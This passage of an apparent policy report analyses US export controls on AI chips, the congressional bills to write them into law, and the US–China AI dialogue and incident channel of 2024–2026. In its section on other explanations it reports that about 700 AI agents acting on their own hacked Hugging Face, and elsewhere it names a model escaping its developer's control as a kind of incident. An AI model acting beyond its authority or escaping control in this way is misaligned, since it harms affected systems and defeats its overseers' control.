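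However, weak orders reflect Beijing's policy as well as Chinese companies' needs. In November 2025 Reuters reported that the Chinese government had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. The United States also put a 25% tariff on the H200s, as Chatham House notes, and the H200 is a generation behind the chips American companies use. Chinese companies have shown far more interest in the newer chips. They have rented them abroad, and smugglers have brought many into China.

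Later orders can't settle the matter, because Nvidia announced in November 2026 that it had stopped its licensed H200 sales. It told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it had sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there in the three months to October, according to *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين* (2026), a report in the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah.

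Chinese developers provide the strongest evidence that the controls still hurt them. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 report on the model V3.2, DeepSeek admitted that the model knew less about the world than the best closed models because DeepSeek had used less computing power to train it. Even critics of the controls, such as Brundage and Werner, think the controls have slowed China's progress on balance, although they think the controls only delay when China gets very powerful AI.

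China's effort to make its own chips also predates the controls. Beijing set up a national investment fund for the industry in 2014, eight years before the October 2022 rules, so lifting the controls probably wouldn't end the effort. The controls did increase demand for domestic chips. Before 2022, a Chinese AI company had little reason to put up with a worse domestic chip when it could buy from Nvidia.

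As China substitutes its own chips for American ones, some American offers therefore lose value much faster than others. A Chinese company that can buy a decent Huawei chip may not care about an H200. But Nvidia's newest chips are improving too, and if they improve faster than Huawei's, an offer to sell the latest generation could become more valuable over time. The American offer loses its appeal mainly when Washington will sell only chips that China can nearly match.

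### Suspicion

The political scientist Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) is the classic account of how two states can frighten each other without either wanting a conflict. Jervis observed that much of what a state does to protect itself makes other states less safe. Those states respond by arming, which leaves the first state no safer. Jervis thought the severity of this dilemma depended on whether attacking was easier than defending, and on whether states could tell offensive preparations from defensive ones.

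| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| States can't tell offensive from defensive preparations | Doubly dangerous | A dilemma, but both sides may be able to feel safe |
| States can tell them apart | No dilemma, but aggression is possible | Doubly stable |

AI seems to belong in the most dangerous part of the table. A cluster of chips can train a model that finds flaws in software, and its owner can use the model to repair those flaws or exploit them. Nobody can tell which use the owner intends by looking at the building. Whether attack has the advantage is less clear, but many officials on both sides fear that a short lead in AI could bring a decisive lead in war.

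Denying chips to a rival may cause even more suspicion than building weapons does. A country that builds missiles can claim to be protecting itself, and its rival can build missiles too. But chip controls are explicitly meant to keep China from having what the United States has. Chinese officials could conclude that safety talks serve the same purpose. They might suspect that an American question about how a Chinese laboratory tests its models was meant to gather intelligence, or that a proposed limit was meant to preserve the American lead. They would then send diplomats with prepared statements instead of engineers who could discuss test results. American officials would take this as a sign that China wasn't serious, and would have less reason to hold back from imposing more controls.

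Paul Triolo, an American analyst of China's technology policy, has argued that openly pursuing a lead makes technical talks harder for this reason. In *There can be no winners in a US-China AI arms race* (2025), he and the technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin described the race as a danger to both countries and urged them to work together on the risks. Brundage and Werner similarly argue that language matters, because Chinese leaders who believe that American AI threatens the Communist Party's rule may cut corners on safety or take more extreme measures, while reassurance would give them more room for precautions.

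The Chinese government's public position fits this account. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI, and condemned using coercive measures to disrupt the supply chain. At a Shanghai conference in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. After reports that the Senate would include three chip bills in its defence legislation, the Chinese embassy in Washington told the United States to "stop blocking and hobbling Chinese companies" (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

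These statements are mostly complaints about trade and development. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University in Beijing, connected the rivalry to safety more directly. At a panel in Paris in February 2025, she said that relations between the two countries were getting worse just as the science was advancing, and that this was damaging cooperation on the risks.

Beijing would have reason to say such things even if the controls had no effect on its willingness to talk, because presenting the controls as an obstacle to safety might persuade safety-minded Americans to oppose them. Chinese negotiators' actions are therefore better evidence than their statements, and they have mostly stayed in the talks. In mid-November 2026, MacCarthy disagreed with the conventional wisdom and expected the safety talks to survive both the tightening of controls and a scandal at Nvidia.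 Days later, Trump and Xi agreed on human involvement in military decisions, even though the remote-access rule had appeared that same week.

Chinese specialists' interest in AI risks has also grown under the controls. In autumn 2026, a committee of the World Internet Conference, which is affiliated with China's internet regulator, published a report on frontier AI safety. According to MacCarthy, the report used Western-style terms and threat assessments. Suspicion has evidently not stopped Chinese experts from studying many of the same dangers as Western experts, but it may limit what they tell Americans about Chinese models. That would matter more for inspections than for a hotline.

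Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) contrasts the spiral model, in which each side's fear increases the other's, with a deterrence model, in which an ambitious state takes restraint as weakness. Relaxing chip controls would help if the spiral model fits China and do harm if the deterrence model does. China's reaction to the controls can't alone show which model fits, because a frightened state and an ambitious one would both object and try to make their own chips.

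### Bargaining chips that acquire defenders

A government may adopt a measure intending to trade it away and then find that it can't. While the measure is in force, companies, officials and politicians make plans that depend on it. Some benefit from it and others come to believe in it, so giving it up looks like a defeat even when the other side offers something in return. Several cases in American arms control test this idea, with mixed results.

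The Safeguard missile defence system worked fairly well as a bargaining chip. In 1970 the Nixon administration argued that Congress should keep paying for Safeguard to give the United States something to trade in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with the Soviet Union. In 1972 the two countries agreed to limit themselves to two missile defence sites each. The United States completed one and closed it in 1976. But Nixon could trade Safeguard partly because it had never been popular. The Senate had come within one vote of stopping it in 1969.

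Long-range cruise missiles, which are small, pilotless jets that fly low and carry a warhead, turned out differently. The Pentagon had little enthusiasm for them in 1973, when Henry Kissinger urged it to develop them, partly as a bargaining chip for the next round of SALT. The missiles became more accurate and the armed services came to want them; Kissinger would later complain that the Pentagon had fallen in love with the missile. When he brought back a possible compromise from Moscow in January 1976, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed it, and President Ford put off an agreement.

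In 1977 President Carter made the missiles still harder to trade away by cancelling the B-1 bomber and planning to put cruise missiles on older bombers instead. Kissinger had wanted to use the missiles as a concession, but the United States now insisted on keeping them. The SALT II treaty of 1979 allowed bombers to carry them within limits, and it restricted ground- and sea-launched versions only until the end of 1981.

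Cruise missiles are also a good counterexample. In December 1979 NATO decided to put 464 ground-launched cruise missiles and 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles in western Europe, and offered to negotiate limits on them if the Soviet Union would restrict its own missiles of similar range. The 1987 treaty eliminated all of these missiles on both sides. Although the missiles had plenty of supporters by then, NATO governments could present the treaty as the success of their policy because NATO had announced the terms of a trade before it deployed any.

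The Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles, raises a slightly different problem. Some of his advisers saw it as leverage, but Reagan wanted to build it. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if the United States would keep its research on the shield in the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and the meeting ended without an agreement.

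Reagan's plan for a missile shield may have helped bring Soviet negotiators to the table, as its defenders argue. But the two leaders failed to agree at Reykjavik because of the shield, and agreement on shorter-range missiles came only after Gorbachev stopped making it conditional on limits to the shield in February 1987. The United States never built the system Reagan had described. Chip controls could similarly block an agreement if each side overestimates what the controls will achieve.

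American politicians already argue that no president should trade away chip controls. In September 2026, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer accused Trump of having "negotiated away our export controls", according to Roll Call. Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted Congress to set the policy by law instead of leaving it to talks with China. Relaxing the controls also helped produce a backlash. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) reports that Representative Brian Mast introduced a bill to give Congress oversight of chip sales as the administration moved to license the H200.

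The best reply is that loosening the controls also has supporters. Nvidia and other technology companies earn money from exports, and in 2025 Nvidia and the White House persuaded Congress to leave the Gain AI Act out of the annual defence bill. The act would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones. Controls have loosened as well as tightened since 2022, which would be surprising if every restriction quickly became permanent.

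That defence weakened in November 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned for 11 days after reports of a relationship with a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies the allegation. House Speaker Mike Johnson then described a "developing consensus" in Congress for limiting chip exports, according to *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (The Korea Times, 2026). Nvidia may also have less reason to fight for access to China now that it expects no revenue there.

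The Senate had split almost evenly over Safeguard, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill on tracking chips by 42 votes to none in March 2026. A president who wanted to trade the controls would probably face a fight more like the one over cruise missiles, without having said beforehand what he or she wanted in return.

### Writing denial into law

The Commerce Department can change its own rules, but a president can't repeal a law alone. In early December 2026, Congress was close to passing three bills on chips as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy. Congress has passed this act every year for more than half a century, so legislators often attach other measures to it.

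The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) would do the most to limit a president's freedom to bargain. Senator Jim Banks and five colleagues from both parties introduced it in April. The bill would immediately end all existing licences to sell advanced AI chips to Chinese companies. The Commerce Department would then have to refuse every new application until 14 days after the administration had sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". The bill sets no deadline for the strategy, so the administration could shorten the freeze by writing it quickly.

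After the freeze, the bill would require the department to refuse licences for any data-centre chip with a processing score (TPP) of 21,000 or more. It would also have to refuse them for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more that were first marketed after 1 January 2026. It could still license older chips below the 21,000 ceiling, such as the H200, but only after sending Congress the details of each sale and waiting at least 30 days.

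The date matters a great deal for bargaining because Nvidia could not design a new chip for China, even one slower than an H200. The best legal offer would be a chip from 2025 or earlier. This would end the "sliding scale" that Rhodium Group described, in which American companies sell China better chips as Chinese ones improve. The department could not change the thresholds until 24 months after it submitted the strategy, and would then need the approval of an interagency committee.

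For each sale, the department would have to certify that the buyer does not support China's military or intelligence services, and that the sale would not harm American customers' supply or the US advantage in installed computing power. A strict reading of the last condition could rule out almost any large sale. The department would also have to certify that the sale does not harm national security, and here a president could argue that a Chinese safety commitment made Americans safer. But the bill has no separate provision for weighing what China offers in return, no presidential waiver, and no expiry date.

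The House version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (House Rules Committee, 2026), would also let Congress block a sale by passing a joint resolution within the 30 days. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, compares this to the review Congress has applied to arms sales since 1976. That comparison suggests the power is weaker than it sounds, because a president can veto a joint resolution and Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way. Public notice would still open each sale to a political fight.

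The bill's strategy would have to address the substitution argument by determining whether China would stop or reduce its own chipmaking if it could buy American chips. The question is sensible, but the bill would cancel the existing licences before anyone had answered it. The strategy must also include a plan "to win the artificial intelligence race", which Chinese officials could quote as proof of what they already suspect.

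The Chip Security Act would less directly affect what a president could offer. It would have the Commerce Department require exporters of advanced AI chips to use location tracking or monitor their inventory, and to report chips that went astray. Industry groups say that the technology is untested and that foreign customers would distrust American products. But a president who wanted to sell China a limited number of chips could use tracking to check where they were, so this is the one bill of the three that could make an exchange easier.

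The MATCH Act concerns the machines that make chips. The original bill, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, would ban sales to China of deep-ultraviolet lithography machines, an older type than extreme-ultraviolet machines, and would name five Chinese chipmakers as restricted companies. Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt similar controls before the United States extended its own law to their companies. The Dutch government objected on behalf of ASML, which expects China to provide about a fifth of its 2026 revenue. Negotiators later softened the bill so that companies would need American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of facing a complete ban.

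If the MATCH Act worked, it would slow China's shift to substitutes for American chips and so keep those chips valuable to China for longer. The AI Overwatch Act would stop the president from offering the most valuable ones, so the two acts together would preserve American leverage but make it very hard to use.

The House passed its defence bill in July by 219 votes to 206, MeriTalk reported, but the Senate's version stalled. Leaders of the two houses then negotiated a final text. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the three bills, according to Al-Eqtisadiah. It reported that the bills had changed only slightly, and that the AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months. If the law took effect that month, the ban would last until at least June 2028. Both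 houses still had to pass the final bill, and the president had to sign it.

### Whether tied hands help

Being unable to concede can be an advantage in bargaining. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) gives the example of a president negotiating with foreign governments. If the president is free to make any deal, they may hold out because they expect him to give way. If the law limits what he can offer, and Congress clearly won't change it in time, they have to accept his terms or go without a deal.

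The political scientist Robert Putnam developed the idea in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) that a negotiator whose legislature will approve only a few possible deals can demand better terms from the other side. But the fewer deals the legislature will approve, the more likely that none will satisfy both countries.

The worked example of a chip trade, in which the leader gained 6 − 4 and the follower 5 − 3, shows both effects. In the table, the leader's loss and the follower's gain from the chips again vary with the size of the shipment, and the two sides are assumed to settle in the middle of their bargaining range.

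| Legal limit on the shipment | Shipments both sides would accept | Leader's gain | Follower's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% to 150% | 1.8 | 2.25 |
| 80% of the original | 60% to 80% | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| 50% of the original | None | No deal | No deal |

A moderate limit helps the leader a lot, but a strict one doesn't help it at all. The AI Overwatch Act seems closer to the strict kind. The best chip it would let the United States sell is the H200, and selling more of them wouldn't help much if Beijing prefers Huawei's chips to chips that old.

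A president who refuses to sell China chips now can still offer them later in exchange for a sufficiently valuable commitment. The law would remove that option for at least 18 months, a long time in AI. It might otherwise change little, since Trump has repeatedly said that China should not have Blackwell chips. Senator Jim Banks' press release *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) presents the bill as writing Trump's own policy into law.

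Schelling's argument is also about making a refusal believable. After four years of controls, Beijing can hardly doubt that Washington is able to refuse. It has much more reason to doubt that relief would last, and the bills would make this worse by making denial hard to lift while leaving the department free to stop licensing H200s at any time.

Congress could limit a president's discretion in a way that supported an exchange with China. A law might deny China advanced chips until inspectors confirmed that it was keeping a particular safety commitment, and then require the department to license a fixed number for as long as it continued to do so. Beijing would know what it had to do, and a later president couldn't withdraw the chips without going back to Congress. The Jackson–Vanik amendment at least let the president lift its restrictions in return for assurances about emigration. The AI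 Overwatch Act, as introduced in the Senate, contains no condition that China could meet to end the ban.

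## What the United States and China agreed while controls changed, 2024–2026

Critics of chip controls expect each new restriction to damage talks on AI safety, while some people who favour a bargain expect relaxing the controls to win commitments. Washington has both tightened and relaxed the controls since 2024 while talking to Beijing about AI, so the record offers a rough test of both ideas. It also shows whether either government has traded a chip control, and for what.

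### Geneva and the nuclear statement

President Biden and President Xi agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments should discuss AI. Officials met for these talks only once during Biden's term, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, a technology official on the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical technology, led the American side. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led a delegation that also included officials from the science and industry ministries.

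American officials had told reporters beforehand that technology controls were not up for negotiation. A week before the meeting, the Commerce Department had revoked some companies' licences to sell chips to Huawei. Afterwards, Washington said it had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and Beijing said it had taken a stern position on American restrictions. Neither government announced an agreement or a date for another meeting.

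Six months later, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this in nearly the same words. On 2 December, the Commerce Department issued its rule on chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory. China answered the next day by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, three materials with uses in electronics and weapons. China did not renounce the nuclear statement, but keeping to it required little.

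### How chips came to be traded for rare earths

In 2025 the United States did give up some technology controls in negotiations with China, but what it wanted in return was minerals.

President Trump announced steep tariffs on most of the world on 2 April 2025. Two days later, China began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets made from them, which manufacturers need for car motors and guided missiles. On 9 April the Commerce Department told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay under the earlier limits. The requirement effectively stopped H20 sales to China.

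China's licensing hurt American industry within weeks. Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week in May because it was short of magnets. The two governments agreed to a truce in Geneva that month, then accused each other of breaking it. At the end of May, Washington cut off sales of chip-design software to China. Negotiators settled that dispute in London in June, and the software ban ended in early July. In mid-July, the administration told Nvidia it would license the H20 after all.

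Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said at the time that the H20 decision was part of the deal on magnets. Treasury Secretary Bessent called the H20 ban a "negotiating chip" that the United States had used in Geneva and London. But Lutnick also said the aim was to sell Chinese developers enough to keep them "addicted" to American technology, and Nvidia's chief executive had been lobbying Trump to allow the sales, so rare earths may not have been the deciding factor. The software ban is a clearer example of a trade, because Washington imposed it during the dispute over magnets and lifted it within weeks of the settlement.

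In August, Trump added a condition that Nvidia and AMD pay the US government 15% of their revenue from these sales. The condition obtained nothing from China. Meanwhile, Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20. Regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws, and the Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remark about addiction had offended senior Chinese officials.

The clearest exchange of controls came that autumn. On 29 September the Commerce Department extended its export blacklist to any company at least half owned by a company already on it. China responded on 9 October with much broader rare-earth controls, which covered even foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese material. Chinese officials would decide case by case whether to allow exports for making advanced chips or for AI with military uses, so China was now also threatening a form of compute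 denial.

After talks in Kuala Lumpur, Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The United States suspended its ownership rule for a year from 10 November, and China suspended its October controls for the same period. Each government announced both parts of the deal. Trump had said before the meeting that he might discuss Nvidia's Blackwell chips with Xi, and said afterwards that he had not.

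In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. He said Xi had responded positively. The Commerce Department issued its rule in January 2026, and neither government announced a Chinese concession in return.

None of these deals involved AI safety, and they may have made a safety deal harder to arrange. Beijing now has good reason to think it can get export controls lifted by withholding something American factories need. Washington may have to keep using its concessions to secure minerals, and it has not been fully satisfied with what it got. Almost eleven months after Busan, the White House was still working to bring rare-earth shipments back to "appropriate levels", according to Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

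### Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December, and AI came up each time. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that they discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May but did not formalise it. That month, Nvidia received licences to sell H200s.

The dialogue started in September, at trade talks in New York between Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson who placed it under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. Diplomats and security officials had handled AI talks in 2024, but now the officials negotiating tariffs and rare earths were in charge of them, which would make it easier to link AI to those issues. Neither government's public statements suggest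 that they offered chips for safety commitments or the reverse.

Xi then paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. A White House fact sheet quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) lists the same two items in very similar terms. Stan reports that both leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua kept to "AI".

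Neither government defined what counts as an incident. Lim and Kok report that Bessent had proposed alerts about incidents that could threaten national security but had not explained how the alerts would work. A narrow reading would leave out most accidents, such as a model that escapes its developer's control but does no serious damage.

Some people on the Chinese side seem to have wanted stricter terms than this. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, draws on conversations with people involved in the negotiations. It sets out three directions for the November talks: a shared definition of serious risk; rules on which incidents to report, how soon and with what information, and on what should happen to a government that fails to report; and a bigger part for China and other countries in discussions of AI. None of the three concerns chips.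 If the post reflects official thinking, Beijing was asking for a fuller version of terms that Washington might have expected to get only by making concessions.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent set out the American aims for the dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its rules on chips and remote access, and on 19 November Trump and Xi met at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen.

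The American and Chinese accounts of Shenzhen differ much more than those of September. Bessent said that the two presidents had agreed that humans must be involved in major military decisions. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports only that Xi said the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". It does not describe this as an agreement or mention military decisions. The omission was probably deliberate, because the same report does say that the two sides agreed on a plan for building a more stable relationship.

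Beijing may think that Xi's general sentence covers military AI, or it may not consider itself bound to anything. The 2026 understanding is broader than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons but much less firmly recorded. If a Chinese official later denied that the agreement existed, the United States could point to little besides Bessent's television interview. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work.

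It is also unclear whether the AI dialogue met again in November as planned. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business publication Caixin, still said the meeting was due that month. Xinhua did not mention the dialogue in its report on Shenzhen.

### The record side by side

| Date | Change in controls | What was agreed on AI | Was one offered for the other? |
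|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | The US revokes some licences to supply Huawei | Nothing, but officials meet in Geneva | No. The US had ruled it out |
| Nov–Dec 2024 | The US restricts more chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory | Humans should control the use of nuclear weapons | No |
| April 2025 | The US stops H20 sales | Nothing | No |
| July–Aug 2025 | The US allows H20 sales again and asks for 15% of revenue | Nothing | No. US officials linked the change to rare earths |
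| Sept–Nov 2025 | The US extends its blacklist to subsidiaries, then suspends the extension | Nothing | No. China suspended its new rare-earth controls in return |
| Dec 2025–Jan 2026 | The US allows H200 sales and asks for 25% of the proceeds | Nothing | No |
| May 2026 | Nvidia receives H200 licences | Nothing formal, but the leaders discuss a dialogue | No public sign of it |
| Sept 2026 | None announced at the summit | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | No public sign of it |
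| Nov 2026 | The US tightens rules on chips and remote access | Humans in major military decisions, by Bessent's account | No public sign of it |

Private offers could have gone unnoticed. But the American officials involved quickly publicized the link between chips and magnets in 2025, and they would have had at least as much reason to publicize a safety concession.

### Whether tightening ends talks

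The simple form of this claim is wrong. China sent a delegation to Geneva a week after Huawei lost some of its suppliers, and Xi received Trump in Shenzhen three days after one of the broadest tightenings of controls since 2022. Washington kept tightening them afterwards. Caixin reported on 24 November that Washington had put the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed and other South-East Asian companies on its export blacklist.

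The Shenzhen meeting is a weaker test than it looks, though. The two leaders had planned it for months, and China was hosting the APEC summit, so cancelling would have embarrassed Xi in front of his other guests. An AI dialogue between officials would be much easier to drop. China could also formally continue the dialogue but stop sending anyone who knew much about AI.

China has broken off talks with the United States over Taiwan. It cut several military channels in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited the island, and suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 because of American weapons sales there. By contrast, it retaliated against chip controls in December 2024 and October 2025 by restricting minerals, which put pressure on Washington to negotiate. The Xinhua report on Shenzhen fits this pattern, since it includes Xi's warning that Taiwan could cause "major disruptions"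 to the relationship but no complaint about chips. Taiwan therefore looks like a greater danger to an AI incident channel than chip controls do.

The best evidence that the controls hindered talks is that the talks lapsed for 28 months after Geneva, while the controls mostly tightened and then became part of a trade war. But a new American administration with other priorities took office in the middle of that period, and American officials had left Geneva with little reason to want a second round. It isn't possible to tell from the record how much each of these contributed to the lapse.

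The milder claim that tightening the controls makes the talks less useful is more plausible. In 2024 the Chinese side spent part of a meeting about AI risk objecting to the controls. George Chen of the Asia Group, an American consultancy, told Lim and Kok that China sees the American wish to widen the gap as the main problem in the AI competition. He still expected cooperation where the two countries' interests coincide, which is roughly what happened in September.

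### Whether loosening buys commitments

The two big relaxations of chip controls, for the H20 in July 2025 and the H200 the following winter, did not lead directly to any promise about AI safety. The next agreement on AI came 14 months after the H20 relaxation and eight months after the January 2026 rule. The nuclear statement came in a year when the United States had only tightened controls.

This is poor evidence about what offering to relax the controls in exchange for a safety commitment would achieve, because the United States never asked for such a commitment when it relaxed them. The weak demand for H200s also suggests that the relaxations were worth less to Beijing than Washington may have assumed. But according to AsiaOne, Bessent thought China was probably many years behind in building its own chip supply. A more advanced chip might therefore have been worth much more to Beijing.

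Loosening the controls could also have helped indirectly. Lutnick said the H20 decision was part of the settlement over magnets, and the suspension of the ownership rule was certainly part of the Busan deal. Those settlements produced the trade truce, which made the 2026 summits possible, and the AI dialogue grew out of the trade talks that maintained the truce. If these steps depended on one another, the United States did indirectly gain something on AI by relaxing its controls. Tariff cuts also contributed to the truce, and nobody can tell how much of it came from relaxing the export controls.

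This indirect route is a weak basis for a lasting safety commitment, because an AI dialogue that depends on the truce may be at risk every few months, when the truce is due to expire. In September 2026 the two sides extended the Kuala Lumpur terms, which appear to include the suspensions on both sides, for only two months. The new end date is 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

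### What kinds of commitment the two sides made

The September channel is a form of incident reporting, the least demanding kind of commitment. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that it could become the first US–China mechanism designed for an AI crisis, and that it requires the two sides only to recognise shared vulnerabilities, not to trust each other. He thought it would need named contacts, a way of classifying incidents and an emergency procedure. By late November neither government had published any of these.

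The record of previous hotlines is not encouraging. In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, doubted that the governments would make good use of the new channel and noted that private companies have no part in it. Companies run most of the systems likely to cause an incident, so a government could fail to report an incident because its own companies had not disclosed it.

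Two of the agreements limit military use. The nuclear statement of 2024 rules out a use that neither government is known to want. The Shenzhen understanding could be more demanding, since weapons that act faster than people can are useful to armies. According to Xinhua, the two militaries also agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. It isn't specific to AI, but it might matter more than the AI channel if an autonomous weapon were involved in a clash at sea.

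The two governments have announced nothing on keeping dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists. Their dealings over stolen technology have been hostile. Lim and Kok report that on 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Beijing called the accusation groundless. Twelve days later the two governments discussed incident alerts in New York, so a direct accusation of theft did not prevent the least demanding kind of agreement.

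The two countries have announced no limits on AI development either, and the American government has been at least as reluctant as the Chinese one to set them. The Straits Times reported that Trump was unwilling in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Stan reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the Washington summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The United States had already asked the G20 group of large economies not to regulate AI. Euronews headlined its report on the two leaders' positions at the APEC summit *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

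Xi risked little by calling for cooperation while Washington was refusing, and his calls don't prove that China would accept a limit that slowed its own companies. But they make it hard to blame the lack of deeper commitments on Chinese resistance to American pressure. As far as the public record shows, the United States has not asked China to limit AI development in return for chips or anything else. Abiri recommends a more modest next step. He argues that incident alerts help only after something has gone wrong, so the two governments should address what a developer must do before releasing a powerful system. Bessent's interest in comparing testing methods comes close to this, although exchanging methods would not oblige anyone to use them.

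### Other explanations for the same events

Three other changes, none involving chips, could explain the agreements of 2026. One is the trade truce, which gave both governments a reason to keep meeting and to avoid a public quarrel. At the Washington summit they also agreed to take forward tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, and China agreed to import at least ten million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028. An AI dialogue that committed neither government to much was easy to add to these agreements.

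Trump's relationship with Xi is another factor. Xi met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, which Ng says he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", which is little reassurance about what happens once either leaves office. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, was more hopeful. He told the Associated Press that the working groups and crisis channels agreed in September might make the stability more durable.

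AI had also become more frightening. In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents, acting on their own, hacked Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing AI models. Lim and Kok connect incidents of this kind to growing demands for independent safety tests and common standards. The two governments had discussed a dialogue in May without setting one up, but in September, after the hack, they agreed on a channel for this sort of incident. The hack explains that choice of subject much better than chip policy does.

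There are also very few events to go on. The two governments have had four notable results on AI, counting Geneva, which produced a meeting but no agreement. Three of the four fell in periods when the United States was tightening controls. If tightening and loosening made no difference, and each result was equally likely to fall in either kind of period, at least three of the four would still fall in periods of tightening about 31% of the time. The uncertainty is larger than this suggests, because the events were not independent and someone else might classify the periods differently.

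Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where, AsiaOne reports, they would have to settle the tariff cuts and the future of the truce. That meeting may be a harder test than Shenzhen, because China would not be the host and Congress may by then have passed the three chip bills, imposing restrictions that Trump could not remove by himself. If Chinese officials still sent engineers to the AI dialogue and agreed on what counts as an incident, that would be much better evidence than Shenzhen that tighter chip controls and safety talks can coexist.

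## How chip access could be exchanged for safety commitments in practice

The United States has not publicly offered China chips in return for a safety commitment, but several people have proposed such trades. Either side could take what it was offered and then break its promise, so much of the work on these proposals is about limiting what a cheater could keep.

### Three proposals

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, supported the chip controls at first. By May 2026 he thought they had failed, because China was only about six months behind. He told The Wire China that removing or loosening them could be a "sweetener" for a pact modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. In return, the Chinese and American governments would each review powerful models before release and stop developers from publishing model weights, the numbers needed to run a model.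 Mallaby would not give up the controls before China agreed to something.

Mallaby's hopes for a pact come largely from an eight-day visit to China, where people kept bringing up AI safety without being asked. He had about 30 conversations and doesn't present them as a survey. His Chinese translator warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in anything but faster progress. Mallaby also thinks Chinese developers may soon restrict their most capable models anyway, to protect China's own networks. If so, Washington would need to trade chip access only for steps China wouldn't take for its own sake, such as stopping companies from releasing abroad the models they had to restrict at home.

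O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposed a club of countries instead of a trade between two. Members would hold their most capable AI systems to common safety standards, share AI's benefits with members that would otherwise miss out, and keep advanced chips and cloud computing from non-members. A member that broke the rules could lose access to the chips and cloud computing. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core. O'Keefe left open whether China could join, but expected the club to be much weaker without it if China learned to make its own advanced chips.

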